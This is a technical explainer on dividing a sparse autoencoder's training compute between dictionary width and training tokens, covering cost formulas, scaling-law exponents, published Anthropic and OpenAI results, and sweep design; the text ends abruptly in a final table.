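# Dividing a sparse autoencoder's training compute between dictionary width and training tokens

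## What a sparse autoencoder is and what its training costs

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that reconstructs the internal states of a larger one, the subject model. It builds each reconstruction from a few items in a long learned list. The list is called the dictionary, and its items are called latents. Researchers train SAEs because latents are often easier to interpret than the subject model's own neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports latents in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science and security holes in code.

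Training an SAE requires choosing the number of latents and the amount of training data. Each extra latent increases the compute needed for every training step, so under a fixed compute budget a larger dictionary gets less data. Templeton and colleagues observed that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries before a latent for them appears, but if a large dictionary stops training early, some of its latents will have been trained on too few examples to converge.

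### From activations to latents

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it holds a vector of d numbers, called the activation vector, for every token. Most work on SAE scaling uses the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) uses Llama-3.1 8B, an open model with d = 4,096, for most of its experiments. An SAE is trained on a large collection of activation vectors, and T is the number of them that the optimiser processes.

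The SAE has two layers. An encoder turns the activation vector x into n numbers, one per latent, and a decoder turns those n numbers back into an estimate x̂ of the original vector. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, write the standard version like this:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The encoder matrix W_enc has n rows and d columns, the decoder matrix W_dec has d rows and n columns, and the b terms are learned offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the subject model's activation space, and x̂ is a sum of these directions, weighted by the latents' activations z.

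Nothing in these two equations makes z sparse. With n several times larger than d, the network could copy its input exactly by using a great many latents at once, and nobody would learn anything from the result. The training loss therefore adds a penalty on activity:

ℒ = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term of the training loss is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' activations multiplied by a coefficient λ. A larger λ gives fewer active latents per token (a lower L0) and a worse reconstruction.

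Shrinking all the activations while lengthening the matching decoder columns lowers the L1 penalty without changing x̂. Gao and colleagues prevent this by rescaling every decoder column to length one after each step, while the training setup in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its column. The L1 term also pushes down every positive activation, including those that a good reconstruction needs at full strength, and this second defect is harder to remove.

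The TopK version drops the penalty. It keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

The decoder stays the same and the loss is just ‖x − x̂‖². With k = 32 and n = 16,384, each reconstruction uses 0.2 percent of the dictionary. The person training the SAE now sets the sparsity directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it.

The usual reason for using many more latents than the subject model's d dimensions is superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by giving them almost perpendicular directions, and that the resulting interference does little harm if each feature is rarely active. A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially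 with d, so d sets no useful upper limit on n.

### Measuring the reconstruction

Raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations, and groups choose different scales. Templeton and colleagues rescale so that the average squared length of a vector equals d, whereas Gao and colleagues rescale every vector to length one. At d = 4,096, equally good reconstructions would differ in raw error by a factor of roughly 4,096. The remedy is to divide by the error of a trivial predictor that always outputs the mean activation x̄:

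normalised MSE = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

A value of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means no improvement on predicting the mean. Explained variance (EV) is one minus this ratio. Kurochkin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders*, instead define it as 1 − Var(x − x̂)/Var(x), which ignores any constant offset in the error. The two definitions agree when the average error is zero, and training the decoder's offset should bring the average error close to zero.

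Neither number is very informative without the sparsity at which it was measured. When Anthropic raised λ from 2 to 10 for autoencoders with 131,072 latents on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, the average number of active latents fell from 82 to 9 and normalised MSE rose from 0.095 to 0.255. A scaling study therefore has to fix a setting that controls sparsity. Anthropic fixes λ at 5 and tracks the whole loss, including the penalty, while OpenAI fixes k and tracks only the reconstruction error. Both losses are proxies for what people want from a dictionary. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that explained variance measures the share of activation variance the dictionary reconstructs, but does not show whether the reconstructed directions account for the subject model's behaviour.

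### The cost of a training run

Nearly all the arithmetic in SAE training is matrix multiplication. The encoder and decoder matrices hold n·d weights each, so 2·n·d together. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supply the accounting that most later studies use. A forward pass takes two operations per weight per token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as much again. That makes six operations per weight per token, and for an SAE:

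C ≈ 6 × 2·n·d × T = 12·n·d·T

A direct count also gives the factor of 12. A training step on an SAE involves six multiplications of encoder or decoder size, each taking 2·n·d operations per token if the software treats every latent as potentially active. Most of that work is wasted because most latents are zero on any given token. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, low-level GPU routines that process only the active latents, for everything except the encoder's forward pass. That pass has to stay dense because finding the k largest latents requires computing all n of them.

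| Multiplication | Dense, operations per token | With sparse kernels |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder forward pass | 2·n·d | 2·n·d |
| Decoder forward pass | 2·n·d | 2·k·d |
| Gradient of the decoder weights | 2·n·d | 2·k·d |
| Gradient of the latents | 2·n·d | 2·k·d |
| Gradient of the encoder weights | 2·n·d | 2·k·d |
| Gradient of the offset b_pre | 2·n·d | negligible (once per batch) |
| Total | 12·n·d | 2·n·d + 8·k·d |

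The operation count falls sixfold in the limit of extreme sparsity, as Gao and colleagues report. At n = 16,384 and k = 32 it falls by a factor of 5.95, so sixfold is a fair estimate for ordinary settings. Time on real hardware may not fall by the same factor. Gao and colleagues do confirm that the encoder's forward pass accounts for much of the remaining compute.

Later engineering has produced smaller savings. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) describes kernels that fold the error calculation into the sparse decoder and run 4 to 5 percent faster than OpenAI's at 65,536 latents. Larger savings have to come from the encoder itself. Kurochkin and colleagues build latents by pairing units of two kinds. Four units of each kind, for example, give sixteen latents, so the encoder computes eight projections instead of sixteen. This method cut encoder operations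 by more than 40 percent and reduced explained variance by less than one point.

None of this changes the shape of the trade-off. Sparse kernels turn 12·n·d·T into roughly 2·n·d·T, and an SAE without the offset b_pre in its encoder, such as Anthropic's, skips the last row of the table and costs 10·n·d·T when dense. In each case the cost is a constant times n times T. (It leaves out the cost of running the subject model to produce the activations, which is the same per token whatever the width.) So for a given subject model and a given budget, the product of width and training tokens is fixed:

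n·T ≈ C / (12·d)

Take d = 4,096 and a budget of about 10^18 operations. Then 12·d is 49,152, and n·T comes to about 2×10^13. These are some of the ways to divide it:

| Latents (n) | Training tokens (T) | Operations per token | Tokens per latent (T/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 1.28 billion | 0.8 billion | 78,000 |
| 32,768 | 640 million | 1.6 billion | 19,500 |
| 65,536 | 320 million | 3.2 billion | 4,900 |
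| 131,072 | 160 million | 6.4 billion | 1,200 |

With sparse kernels every row would cost about 1.7×10^17 operations, or equivalently the original 10^18 would stretch to an n·T of about 1.2×10^14.

The rows use the same amount of compute but produce dictionaries of different quality. Koriagin and colleagues trained dictionaries of these widths on layer 15 of Llama-3.1 8B, with an average of 32 active latents per token, and two of their runs match this compute budget exactly. The 16,384-latent dictionary reached an explained variance of 0.653 after 1.28 billion tokens, and the 32,768-latent one reached 0.680 after 640 million. Their closest run to the bottom row, with 131,072 latents and 128 million tokens, reached 0.673 with a fifth less compute. They give no error bars, and training the widest dictionary on the full budget might well close its small gap with the 32,768-latent one. The narrowest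 dictionary looks like a poor use of this budget, at least if the goal is explained variance.

With an L1 penalty, moving along the table can also change the sparsity. Anthropic mentions cases in which halving the latents and doubling the training, which keeps compute the same, changed the error and the L1 term by less than 1 percent but cut L0 by 30 percent. Two runs with nearly equal loss may therefore produce rather different dictionaries. TopK avoids this because the researcher fixes k.

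### Power laws and their exponents

Repeating such a comparison at several compute budgets gives the best width and the best token count for each budget. Researchers summarise the results with power laws, which have the form y = a·x^b. Doubling x multiplies y by 2^b, whatever the starting value of x. A power law is a straight line of slope b on a plot with logarithmic axes, so people fit power laws on those axes.

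A small exponent means that loss falls slowly as scale increases. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss of language models falls with the number of parameters to the power −0.076. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, and halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. Many fits also add a constant, y = a·x^b + e, where e is an irreducible loss. The line on a logarithmic plot then bends as the loss approaches e. The exponent in such a fit describes only the loss above e, so it is not comparable with an exponent from a fit without the constant. Gao and colleagues found that adding the constant substantially improved their fits for SAEs.

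The exponents for width and tokens are tied together by the cost formula. Suppose the best width grows as n = a·C^p and the best token count as T = b·C^q. Every optimal run still has to spend exactly its budget, so

12·d · a·C^p · b·C^q = C

The right-hand side grows in proportion to C and the left-hand side grows as C^(p+q), so they can match at every budget only if p + q = 1. One exponent therefore determines the other. If a study fits the two separately, a sum well away from one suggests a bad fit or a cost that is not proportional to n·T.

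Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, use the same identity for language models, where two well-known studies had disagreed. Kaplan's team put the exponents at 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for tokens, while the 2022 Chinchilla study put both at 0.50. For ten times the compute, Kaplan's exponents imply 5.4 times the parameters and 1.9 times the tokens, and Chinchilla's imply 3.2 times each. Pearce and Song attribute much of the disagreement to Kaplan's team leaving embedding parameters out of the count and working with small models, where those parameters are a large share of the total. What gets counted also matters for SAEs, where n can include many latents that never activate.

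The exponents also determine whether a rule of thumb about tokens per latent holds at a different compute budget. The best ratio T/n scales as C^(1−2p), which is constant only when p is one half. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the ratio of tokens to parameters in language models is roughly constant because loss happens to fall at about the same rate with size as with data. If p were 0.73 instead, the best ratio would drop to about a third with every tenfold increase in compute, and a ratio copied from a small pilot run would make the large dictionary too narrow for its budget.

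## What Anthropic and OpenAI measured

Experiments are needed to determine whether p is one half for sparse autoencoders. Anthropic's interpretability team ran a sweep on a small transformer in April 2024 and reported results for Claude 3 Sonnet a month later. OpenAI fitted a loss curve for GPT-4 that June, and an academic group did the same for text embeddings in August. All of them found that loss falls slowly and fairly smoothly as compute grows, but they reported much less about how to split the compute. Anthropic reported that the best width grows somewhat faster than the best number of training steps, which puts p above one half, but the papers on Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and text embeddings give no value for p.

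### Anthropic's sweep on a four-layer transformer

Jack Lindsey and four colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer. They varied the number of latents and the number of training steps, and held everything else constant, including learning rate, batch size and optimiser settings. Because the batch size was constant, the number of steps is proportional to T.

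For each compute budget, the team found the lowest loss that any run had reached and the width and step count that produced it. These points make up the compute-optimal frontier.

The loss was the squared error plus five times the L1 term. Losses computed with different coefficients are not comparable, and Anthropic chooses the coefficient that gives the most useful latents for later analysis. The trends were qualitatively similar when the team weighted the two terms differently or tracked L0 instead of L1, so they are unlikely to result from the choice of five, although the exponents could still differ.

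In a companion note in the same update, the team gives its default as 200,000 steps with batches of 2,048 or 4,096 activation vectors. Its example runs had 131,072 latents and used batches of 4,096. At 200,000 steps, that comes to 819 million training tokens, or 6,250 per latent. The team treated the default as a starting point and used its scaling laws to adjust both the step count and the learning rate.

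Anthropic asked readers to treat the update like early results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. The team expected the details to vary with the subject model, the layer and the optimiser settings, and said that tuning the learning rate together with width and steps might change the trends. It still expected many of the qualitative trends to hold broadly, and recommended that other groups run their own sweeps.

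### The findings for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues applied the same approach to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet. They used the same loss, and they trained for a single epoch, so no activation vector appeared twice. They report three findings for the range of budgets they tested:

- With the best choice of width and steps at each budget, loss falls approximately as a power law in compute.
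- The best number of latents and the best number of steps both grow approximately as power laws in compute.
- The best number of latents generally grows "somewhat more quickly" than the best number of steps, though this may change at higher budgets.

Templeton and colleagues don't report an exponent for any of these power laws, a compute budget or a step count. They also withheld Claude 3 Sonnet's size and left the units off certain plots because the model is proprietary. A version of the paper posted in 2026 describes the scaling results in the same words. Without the missing numbers, nobody outside Anthropic can place their own run on the paper's frontier.

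The third finding still implies that p, the exponent for width, is above one half, because it is larger than the exponent for tokens and the two add up to one. The best number of tokens per latent therefore shrinks as the budget grows. Over a long extrapolation, small differences in p lead to large differences in the predicted width and number of tokens.

Take the example run with 131,072 latents and 819 million tokens, and suppose that it lies on the frontier for its subject model, which Anthropic does not claim. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet was 256 times as wide. For a dictionary of that width on the same subject model, three possible values of p would give these training runs:

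| Width exponent p | Compute, relative to the small run | Training tokens | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 66,000 times | 210 billion | 6,250 |
| 0.55 | 24,000 times | 77 billion | 2,280 |
| 0.60 | 10,300 times | 33 billion | 980 |

Both 0.55 and 0.60 would fit the phrase "somewhat more quickly", but the tokens they require differ by more than a factor of two. Anthropic's result supports increasing width faster than training length as the budget grows, but it is not precise enough to set a token count.

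### Why the trend might change

Another result in the same paper supports the warning about higher budgets. Templeton and colleagues checked which of 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) had their own latent. In all three of their dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having one when its frequency in the training text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens.

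Doubling the live width therefore adds concepts that are about half as common. If a concept has to appear some fixed number of times during training before the SAE learns it, a dictionary with twice as many latents needs twice as many tokens. T then has to grow in proportion to n, which corresponds to p = 0.5.

With p above one half, tokens per latent would keep falling, and at some budget the rarest concepts the dictionary has room for would appear too seldom for it to learn. Extra width would then no longer be worth the compute, and the best p would drift back towards one half. Templeton and colleagues only suppose that learning a concept takes a fixed number of appearances, and they measured concept frequency with a simple text search, which confuses the element lead with the verb, for instance. Still, the argument is a reason to think that a width exponent measured on small runs could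 be too high for very large ones.

### How Anthropic used the fit

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. They used the scaling analysis to choose the number of training steps for the largest, aiming to minimise the loss for a fixed compute budget. But the cost formula determines the number of steps once the budget and width are fixed, so presumably the analysis picked width and steps together, and the team rounded the width to a power of two.

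All three dictionaries explained at least 65 percent of the variance with fewer than 300 active latents per token on average. The larger ones had latents for rarer concepts but also more dead latents (2, 35 and 65 percent, from the smallest dictionary to the largest). The paper does not say that the analysis set the training length of the two smaller dictionaries. If only the largest was on the frontier, some of the differences between the three may come from training length rather than width.

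The frontier also depends on the simplification of using one learning rate throughout the sweep. The team tuned the learning rate only afterwards, at the widths and step counts selected from the sweep.

### OpenAI's frontier for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues followed Anthropic's procedure with TopK autoencoders, which they trained on the residual stream five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They call the lowest normalised MSE at each compute budget L(C), and their fit is:

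L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

Here C is the SAE's training compute divided by the compute that OpenAI spent on pretraining GPT-4. The runs cover values of C from about a billionth to about a hundred-thousandth. The constant 0.09 is the irreducible loss. The other term is the reducible part, and its coefficient of 0.056 is the value it would take at C = 1, if someone spent as much on the autoencoder as on GPT-4 itself. The formula gives these losses:

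| C (fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute) | Reducible part | Normalised MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−9 | 0.319 | 0.409 |
| 10^−7 | 0.217 | 0.307 |
| 10^−5 | 0.147 | 0.237 |
| 1 (far outside the measured range) | 0.056 | 0.146 |

Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^−0.084, or 0.82, so it removes about 18 percent. To halve the reducible part, compute has to grow by a factor x for which x^−0.084 = 1/2:

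x = 2^(1/0.084) ≈ 3,800

Halving the part of the loss that shrinks with compute takes about 3,650 to 4,030 times as much compute, a range that reflects only rounding in the published exponent. The measurements span a factor of roughly 10,000 in compute, enough for a little more than one such halving. Halving the whole loss from 0.41 would take about 200,000 times the compute, because the constant term does not shrink.

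Templeton and colleagues believe that finding all the features in every layer of a model like Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more compute than training the model did. On OpenAI's scale, C would be well above 1, which is at least five orders of magnitude beyond the last measured point and too far to trust the formula.

Gao and colleagues did not expect to find an irreducible term, since a large enough autoencoder can in principle reconstruct its input perfectly. They hypothesized that the fit needs one because activations contain components with different amounts of structure, down to pure noise, which latents capture very inefficiently. To test how noise behaves, they trained autoencoders to convergence on random Gaussian vectors with 768 dimensions. The loss scaled as width to the power −0.04, compared with about −0.26 for real activations of similar dimension from GPT-2 small, an earlier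 and much smaller OpenAI model. The loss from such noise would look almost constant over any range of widths that is practical to measure.

If this is the explanation, 0.09 is not a true floor, and its value depends on the range of the fit. It already makes up 38 percent of the predicted loss at C = 10^−5, although the measured losses stay well above it. The constant also affects the exponent, which would be about −0.06 instead of −0.084 for a power law without a constant drawn through the two ends of the fitted curve.

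### What the OpenAI fit leaves open

L(C) gives the loss at the best split, but not the split itself. Gao and colleagues show the number of latents on a colour scale marked from ten thousand to ten million, but they publish no formula for how the best width grows along the frontier. If the narrowest and widest dictionaries sit at the two ends of the frontier, width grows by about three orders of magnitude while compute grows by four, which would put p near 0.75. This estimate relies on the ends of a colour scale rather than fitted optima, so it is only a hint that OpenAI's runs follow a trend in the same direction as Anthropic's.

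The paper gives neither GPT-4's pretraining compute nor the dimension d of its activations, so a reader cannot convert a value of C into a number of operations or a product n·T. The exponent is the easiest part of the formula to compare with other work because, unlike the coefficient 0.056, it does not depend on the unit of compute.

The smallest models lie off the fitted trend, so a small pilot study could give a misleading line. Gao and colleagues found that batch size and gradient clipping (a cap on the size of each update) affect L(C) substantially. They used batches of 131,072 tokens for most experiments, at least 32 times Anthropic's, so an SAE trained on the same number of tokens received at most one thirty-second as many updates. The GPT-4 runs needed clipping to stay stable at higher learning rates. Another group using small batches and no clipping could get a different curve from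 the same activations.

OpenAI's largest dictionary had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens, about 2,500 per latent. The team wanted to train it to convergence but did not have the compute, so this ratio is not a measured optimum. The team also doubted that L(C) was a good guide to training length, because a wider dictionary can reach a lower error more easily without having better latents.

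### A small study on text embeddings

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted compute curves for autoencoders trained on text embeddings, each of which is a single vector that represents a whole passage. They used an OpenAI model to embed 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts, and trained a separate set of TopK autoencoders on each collection. The dictionaries had between 3,072 and 12,288 latents, and none had dead latents at the end of training.

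Their fits have no irreducible term, and there is one for each value of k:

| Active latents (k) | Fitted loss | Compute factor to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.84 · C^(−0.11) | 550 |
| 32 | 5.25 · C^(−0.13) | 210 |
| 64 | 8.03 · C^(−0.16) | 76 |
| 128 | 2.80 · C^(−0.13) | 210 |

The curve becomes steeper as k rises from 16 to 64, then flatter at 128. It is hard to tell how meaningful this pattern is, because the widths span only a fourfold range and the exponents are rounded to two digits. All four exponents are about two to three times as large as the −0.06 that OpenAI's curve gives without a constant, so loss falls faster with compute here. The narrow fields the abstracts come from or the small size of the dictionaries might explain the difference.

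The coefficients in the table do not reproduce the reported errors when operations are counted with the usual formula, 12·n·d·T. By that formula, training the widest dictionary took about 3×10^15 operations, for which the k = 16 fit predicts a normalised MSE of 0.08. O'Neill and colleagues report 0.19 to 0.20 for that dictionary. A constant factor missing from their compute count, such as the batch size of 1,024, would explain most of the gap. It would not affect the exponents, which are the only part of these fits worth using in another setting.

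The exponents also come from an unusual training regime. The autoencoders trained for about 13,200 steps on 1,024 abstracts each, for a total of 13.5 million presentations. That is about 50 passes through the astronomy collection and 88 through the machine-learning collection. More compute in this study mostly meant more passes over the same data, whereas Anthropic used each activation once. Koriagin and colleagues have since measured the number of unique activations and the total number of presentations as separate variables.

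The embeddings study does not report a width exponent either, and one would be hard to estimate from its results. It included only five widths for each k, so the best width along the frontier can take at most five values.

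## Designing a sweep that gives an unbiased answer

To estimate p for a new subject model, a researcher trains autoencoders at many combinations of width and training length and fits a trend to the best ones. The set-up of these runs can change the fitted exponent a great deal. Language models provide a well-documented case. Kaplan's team and the Chinchilla study reported very different exponents for model size, and Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, used more than 900 training runs to find out why. They approximated Kaplan's set-up and then corrected one choice after another:

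| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Count the cost of the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the learning-rate warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each token budget | 0.57 |
| Drop the decay, but tune the optimiser for each model size | 0.50 |

The first value is close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's team measured before adjusting for batch size. The better-known 0.73 includes that adjustment.

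The mistakes distorted the small runs most. Leaving out the output layer missed about 90 percent of the compute for the smallest models but only 10 percent for the largest. The warmup, during which the learning rate climbs from zero, lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which for small models was about as long as the best total training length or longer. A fixed batch of 524,288 tokens left small models with only a few hundred updates. The long warmup and the large batch both made the best token count look too high at small budgets, so it appeared to grow too slowly as budgets increased, and the best model size appeared to grow too fast.

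An error of the same proportion at every budget would not have changed the exponent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* shows this by altering the model sizes in the Chinchilla data. Multiplying every size by one constant hardly changed the fitted exponents. When up to 40 million parameters were added or subtracted instead, the exponent that links loss to model size ranged from 0.20 to 0.48.

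By the same reasoning, if an SAE sweep finds the right width at its smallest budget but is off by a factor of r at its largest, and the budgets span a factor of R, then its estimate of p is off by about log r / log R. A twofold error shifts p by 0.075 across a 10,000-fold range of budgets and by 0.15 across a 100-fold range. A shift of 0.15 is probably larger than the difference between an even split and what Anthropic meant by "somewhat more quickly".

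### Fix the sparsity or the penalty

The researcher first has to hold sparsity constant, because sparsity can affect the error more than width does. Koriagin and colleagues trained three kinds of SAE with 32,768 latents on 640 million tokens. TopK, with k = 32 active latents per token, explained 68.1 percent of the variance. JumpReLU, which sets every activation below a learned threshold to zero, settled at about 100 active latents per token and explained 76.3 percent. That difference of 8.2 points is larger than the 6.7 points gained by going from 16,384 to 131,072 latents at the largest token budget.

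A TopK sweep is best run at the k of the final dictionary, because Gao and colleagues found that the converged loss falls faster with width when k is larger.

With an L1 penalty, the coefficient λ has to stay fixed because it is part of the loss that the sweep compares. In Anthropic's runs on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the L1 term from 30.4 to 12.5. The penalty, which is λ times that term, still rose from 61 to 125, and the reconstruction error also rose. For a given dictionary size, the lowest achievable loss cannot fall as λ rises. If λ varied within a sweep, the runs with the smallest λ would therefore tend to have the lowest loss, regardless of width.

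L0 can change even when λ is fixed, as it did when it dropped by 30 percent between Anthropic runs with nearly equal losses. L0 is also a poor quantity to match runs on, because it counts every nonzero activation equally, whereas MSE and L1 depend on the activations' sizes. The λ = 5 run on the same four-layer transformer had 33 active latents per token and an L1 term of 19.1. If ten of those latents had activations of 0.01 each, switching them off would cut L0 by 30 percent but L1 by only 0.5 percent. Longer training may well remove such weak activations, though Anthropic doesn't report their sizes.

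### Choose the widths and token counts

At each compute budget, the grid should include widths on both sides of the likely optimum. Porian and colleagues used 16 model sizes, each about 1.4 times the one before, and 12 budgets, each twice the one before. In the experiment with learning-rate decay, they trained seven models per budget.

A grid built for another purpose may not contain the comparison that matters. Koriagin and colleagues combined four widths with three token counts to study how often a run can reuse its data. Only three pairs of those combinations cost the same:

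| Compute (operations) | Narrower dictionary, 1.28 billion tokens | Wider dictionary, 640 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1×10^18 | 16,384 latents: EV 0.653 | 32,768 latents: EV 0.680 |
| 2×10^18 | 32,768 latents: EV 0.681 | 65,536 latents: EV 0.700 |
| 4×10^18 | 65,536 latents: EV 0.703 | 131,072 latents: EV 0.711 |

The wider dictionary did better each time, by a shrinking margin. Two points per budget can show which one is better but can't locate a minimum.

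Families of released dictionaries are even less suitable. Google DeepMind trained its Gemma Scope SAEs on 4 billion tokens at widths up to about 16,000, on 8 billion from 32,000 to 524,000, and on 16 billion at one million. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) fits scaling exponents to this family and notes that the exponents depend on this token schedule. Its control experiment trains every width under the same convergence rule.

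Compute estimates that count only the dictionary width n are also noticeably too low at small widths. With sparse kernels, an SAE uses 2·n·d + 8·k·d operations per token, which equals 2·d·(n + 4k). Leaving out 4k is an additive error, like leaving out the output layer. At k = 32, 4k is 6 percent of n for 2,048 latents and 0.1 percent for 131,072. At k = 128, it is 25 percent of n for 2,048 latents, enough to change the slope of a fit that includes that width.

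### Tune the optimiser for each run

After their fixed-rate sweep on Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues tuned the learning rate and found that the best rate fell approximately as a power of compute. They extrapolated this trend to choose a narrow range of rates for the large runs. Gao and colleagues found that the largest rate at which training converges scales as 1/√n, where n is the dictionary width, so making the dictionary 16 times as wide cuts that rate to a quarter. They also found that the best rate was about four times smaller for the converged loss L(N) than for the compute-optimal loss L(C), so a rate taken from a converged run would be too low for a compute-limited sweep.

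Suppose a researcher tunes the learning rate on a narrow dictionary and uses it for every width. The rate is too high for wide dictionaries and adds an excess loss g(n) that grows with the width n. At a fixed budget, the researcher then minimises L(n) + g(n) instead of L(n). At the true optimum, L is flat and g is rising, so the minimum of the sum lies at a smaller width. The shift is largest at high budgets, where the best dictionaries are widest. This makes the best width appear to grow too slowly with compute, so the fitted exponent p is too low.

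Training length complicates this argument. At a fixed compute budget, the narrowest dictionaries train the longest, and longer runs may also do better with lower learning rates. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports this for language models, even under a scheme that makes the best learning rate independent of width. A learning rate that is too high could therefore hurt both the narrowest and the widest dictionaries.

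*Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) found that the best learning rate for language models follows compute more closely than it follows model size or data alone. At equal compute, it barely changed with the split between size and data. If SAEs behave the same way, one learning rate per compute budget would be enough, and using a single rate for the whole sweep would distort L(C) more than it would distort the estimated best split. Anthropic's measurements can't settle this because Anthropic took them along the compute-optimal frontier, where width, tokens and compute all grow together.

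Anthropic's own width exponent could also be biased in either direction. The true p is higher if the fixed learning rate suited the small budgets and was too high for wide dictionaries. It is lower if the rate suited the large budgets, because the small runs then learned too slowly and needed extra tokens. Koriagin and colleagues used a peak rate of 3×10^−4 at every width. If the best rate follows OpenAI's 1/√n rule for the largest usable rate, it was 2.8 times lower for their widest dictionary than for their narrowest, and their comparison may understate the benefit of width.

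To fix this, a researcher can first run a small sweep of learning rates, spaced by factors of two, at a few widths and training lengths. They can then fit the best rate as a power of n times a power of T and use the formula to set the rate for each run in the main grid. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), a guide for high-energy physics, uses a similar method to set learning rate and batch size together, so that every run starts at its own predicted optimum. Porian and colleagues' tuning sweep used about as much compute as one of their scaling experiments, but they estimate that sweeping only models of 57 million parameters or fewer would have given similar settings with 7 percent of that compute.

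Batch size and gradient clipping also need attention because they strongly affect L(C). Gao and colleagues found that clipping had no substantial effect on L(N), and that batch size had little effect once the other optimiser settings were appropriate. This is presumably because a converged run, unlike a compute-limited one, has time to make up for inefficient early training.

Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, offers a way to estimate how a fixed batch size tilts the split. The proposed loss for a language model with N parameters, a batch of M tokens and S steps is:

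L = e + a/N^α + b/M^β + c/S^γ

The token count is T = M·S. With the best batch size for each T, the sum of the last two terms shrinks as T^(−τ), where τ = βγ/(β+γ). With a fixed batch size, the third term is constant and only the step term shrinks, as T^(−γ). The best model size grows as compute to the power τ/(α+τ) with the best batch size and γ/(α+γ) with a fixed one.

In Schaipp's main fit, τ is about 0.43·γ. If α equals τ, the exponent for model size is 0.50 with the best batch sizes and 1/1.43, or about 0.70, with a fixed batch size. The higher value would be correct for someone who keeps that batch size but would mislead anyone who enlarges the batch for the final run. These numbers come from language models, so only the direction is likely to carry over to SAEs. That direction agrees with what Porian and colleagues found.

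A full batch-size sweep at every grid point is unnecessary under this law. Schaipp used only two randomly chosen batch sizes for each combination of model size and token count, and recovered nearly the same rule for the best batch size with 68 runs instead of 246.

### Finish every run that uses decay

A researcher can save compute by training each width in one long run and reading the loss at many points. This works only if the loss at each point matches the final loss of a shorter run that ended there. Anthropic's set-up breaks that condition because it lowers the learning rate linearly to zero over the last 20 percent of steps. Halfway through a 200,000-step run, the rate is still at its peak. A run planned for 100,000 steps would have spent its last 20,000 lowering the rate, which usually reduces the loss. The long run's midpoint loss therefore usually overstates the shorter run's final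 loss.

If every width trains on the same number of tokens T, the resulting bias pulls p towards 1. Each loss curve drops near its end, so the lowest curve at a given budget tends to be one that is just finishing. Since T is fixed, the width that finishes at budget C is proportional to C, so the best width appears to grow in proportion to compute.

More recent recipes have the same problem. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also starts the learning-rate decay after 80 percent of training. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe keeps the decay over the last 20 percent and also raises the sparsity penalty linearly over the entire run. A checkpoint from the midpoint has trained under at most half the final penalty, so its loss is not comparable with that of a finished run, just as losses at different λ are not comparable.

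One solution is a constant learning rate, which Gao and colleagues used at OpenAI. They tried several decay schedules and found no consistent reduction in the tokens needed to converge. For language models, Porian and colleagues reached an exponent of 0.50 without any decay. Matching the decay to each budget had only moved their exponent from 0.60 to 0.57, and the matched runs took about twice the compute. The matched runs did reach lower losses, so a constant-rate sweep may give the right split but predict too high a loss for a final run with decay.

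If the learning rate decays over the last 20 percent of training, one shared run can replace the separate runs for each training length. The researcher keeps the shared run at the peak rate and starts a decay phase from it for each length. For lengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 units, separate runs take 15 units of training. The shared run takes 6.4 units and the four decay phases take 3, for a total of 9.4. The saving disappears if another setting, such as Anthropic's 2025 sparsity penalty, also depends on the planned length.

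### Three ways to find the optimum

| Method | Runs it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Lower envelope of training curves | One long run per width, without decay | Few candidate widths, and schedule effects |
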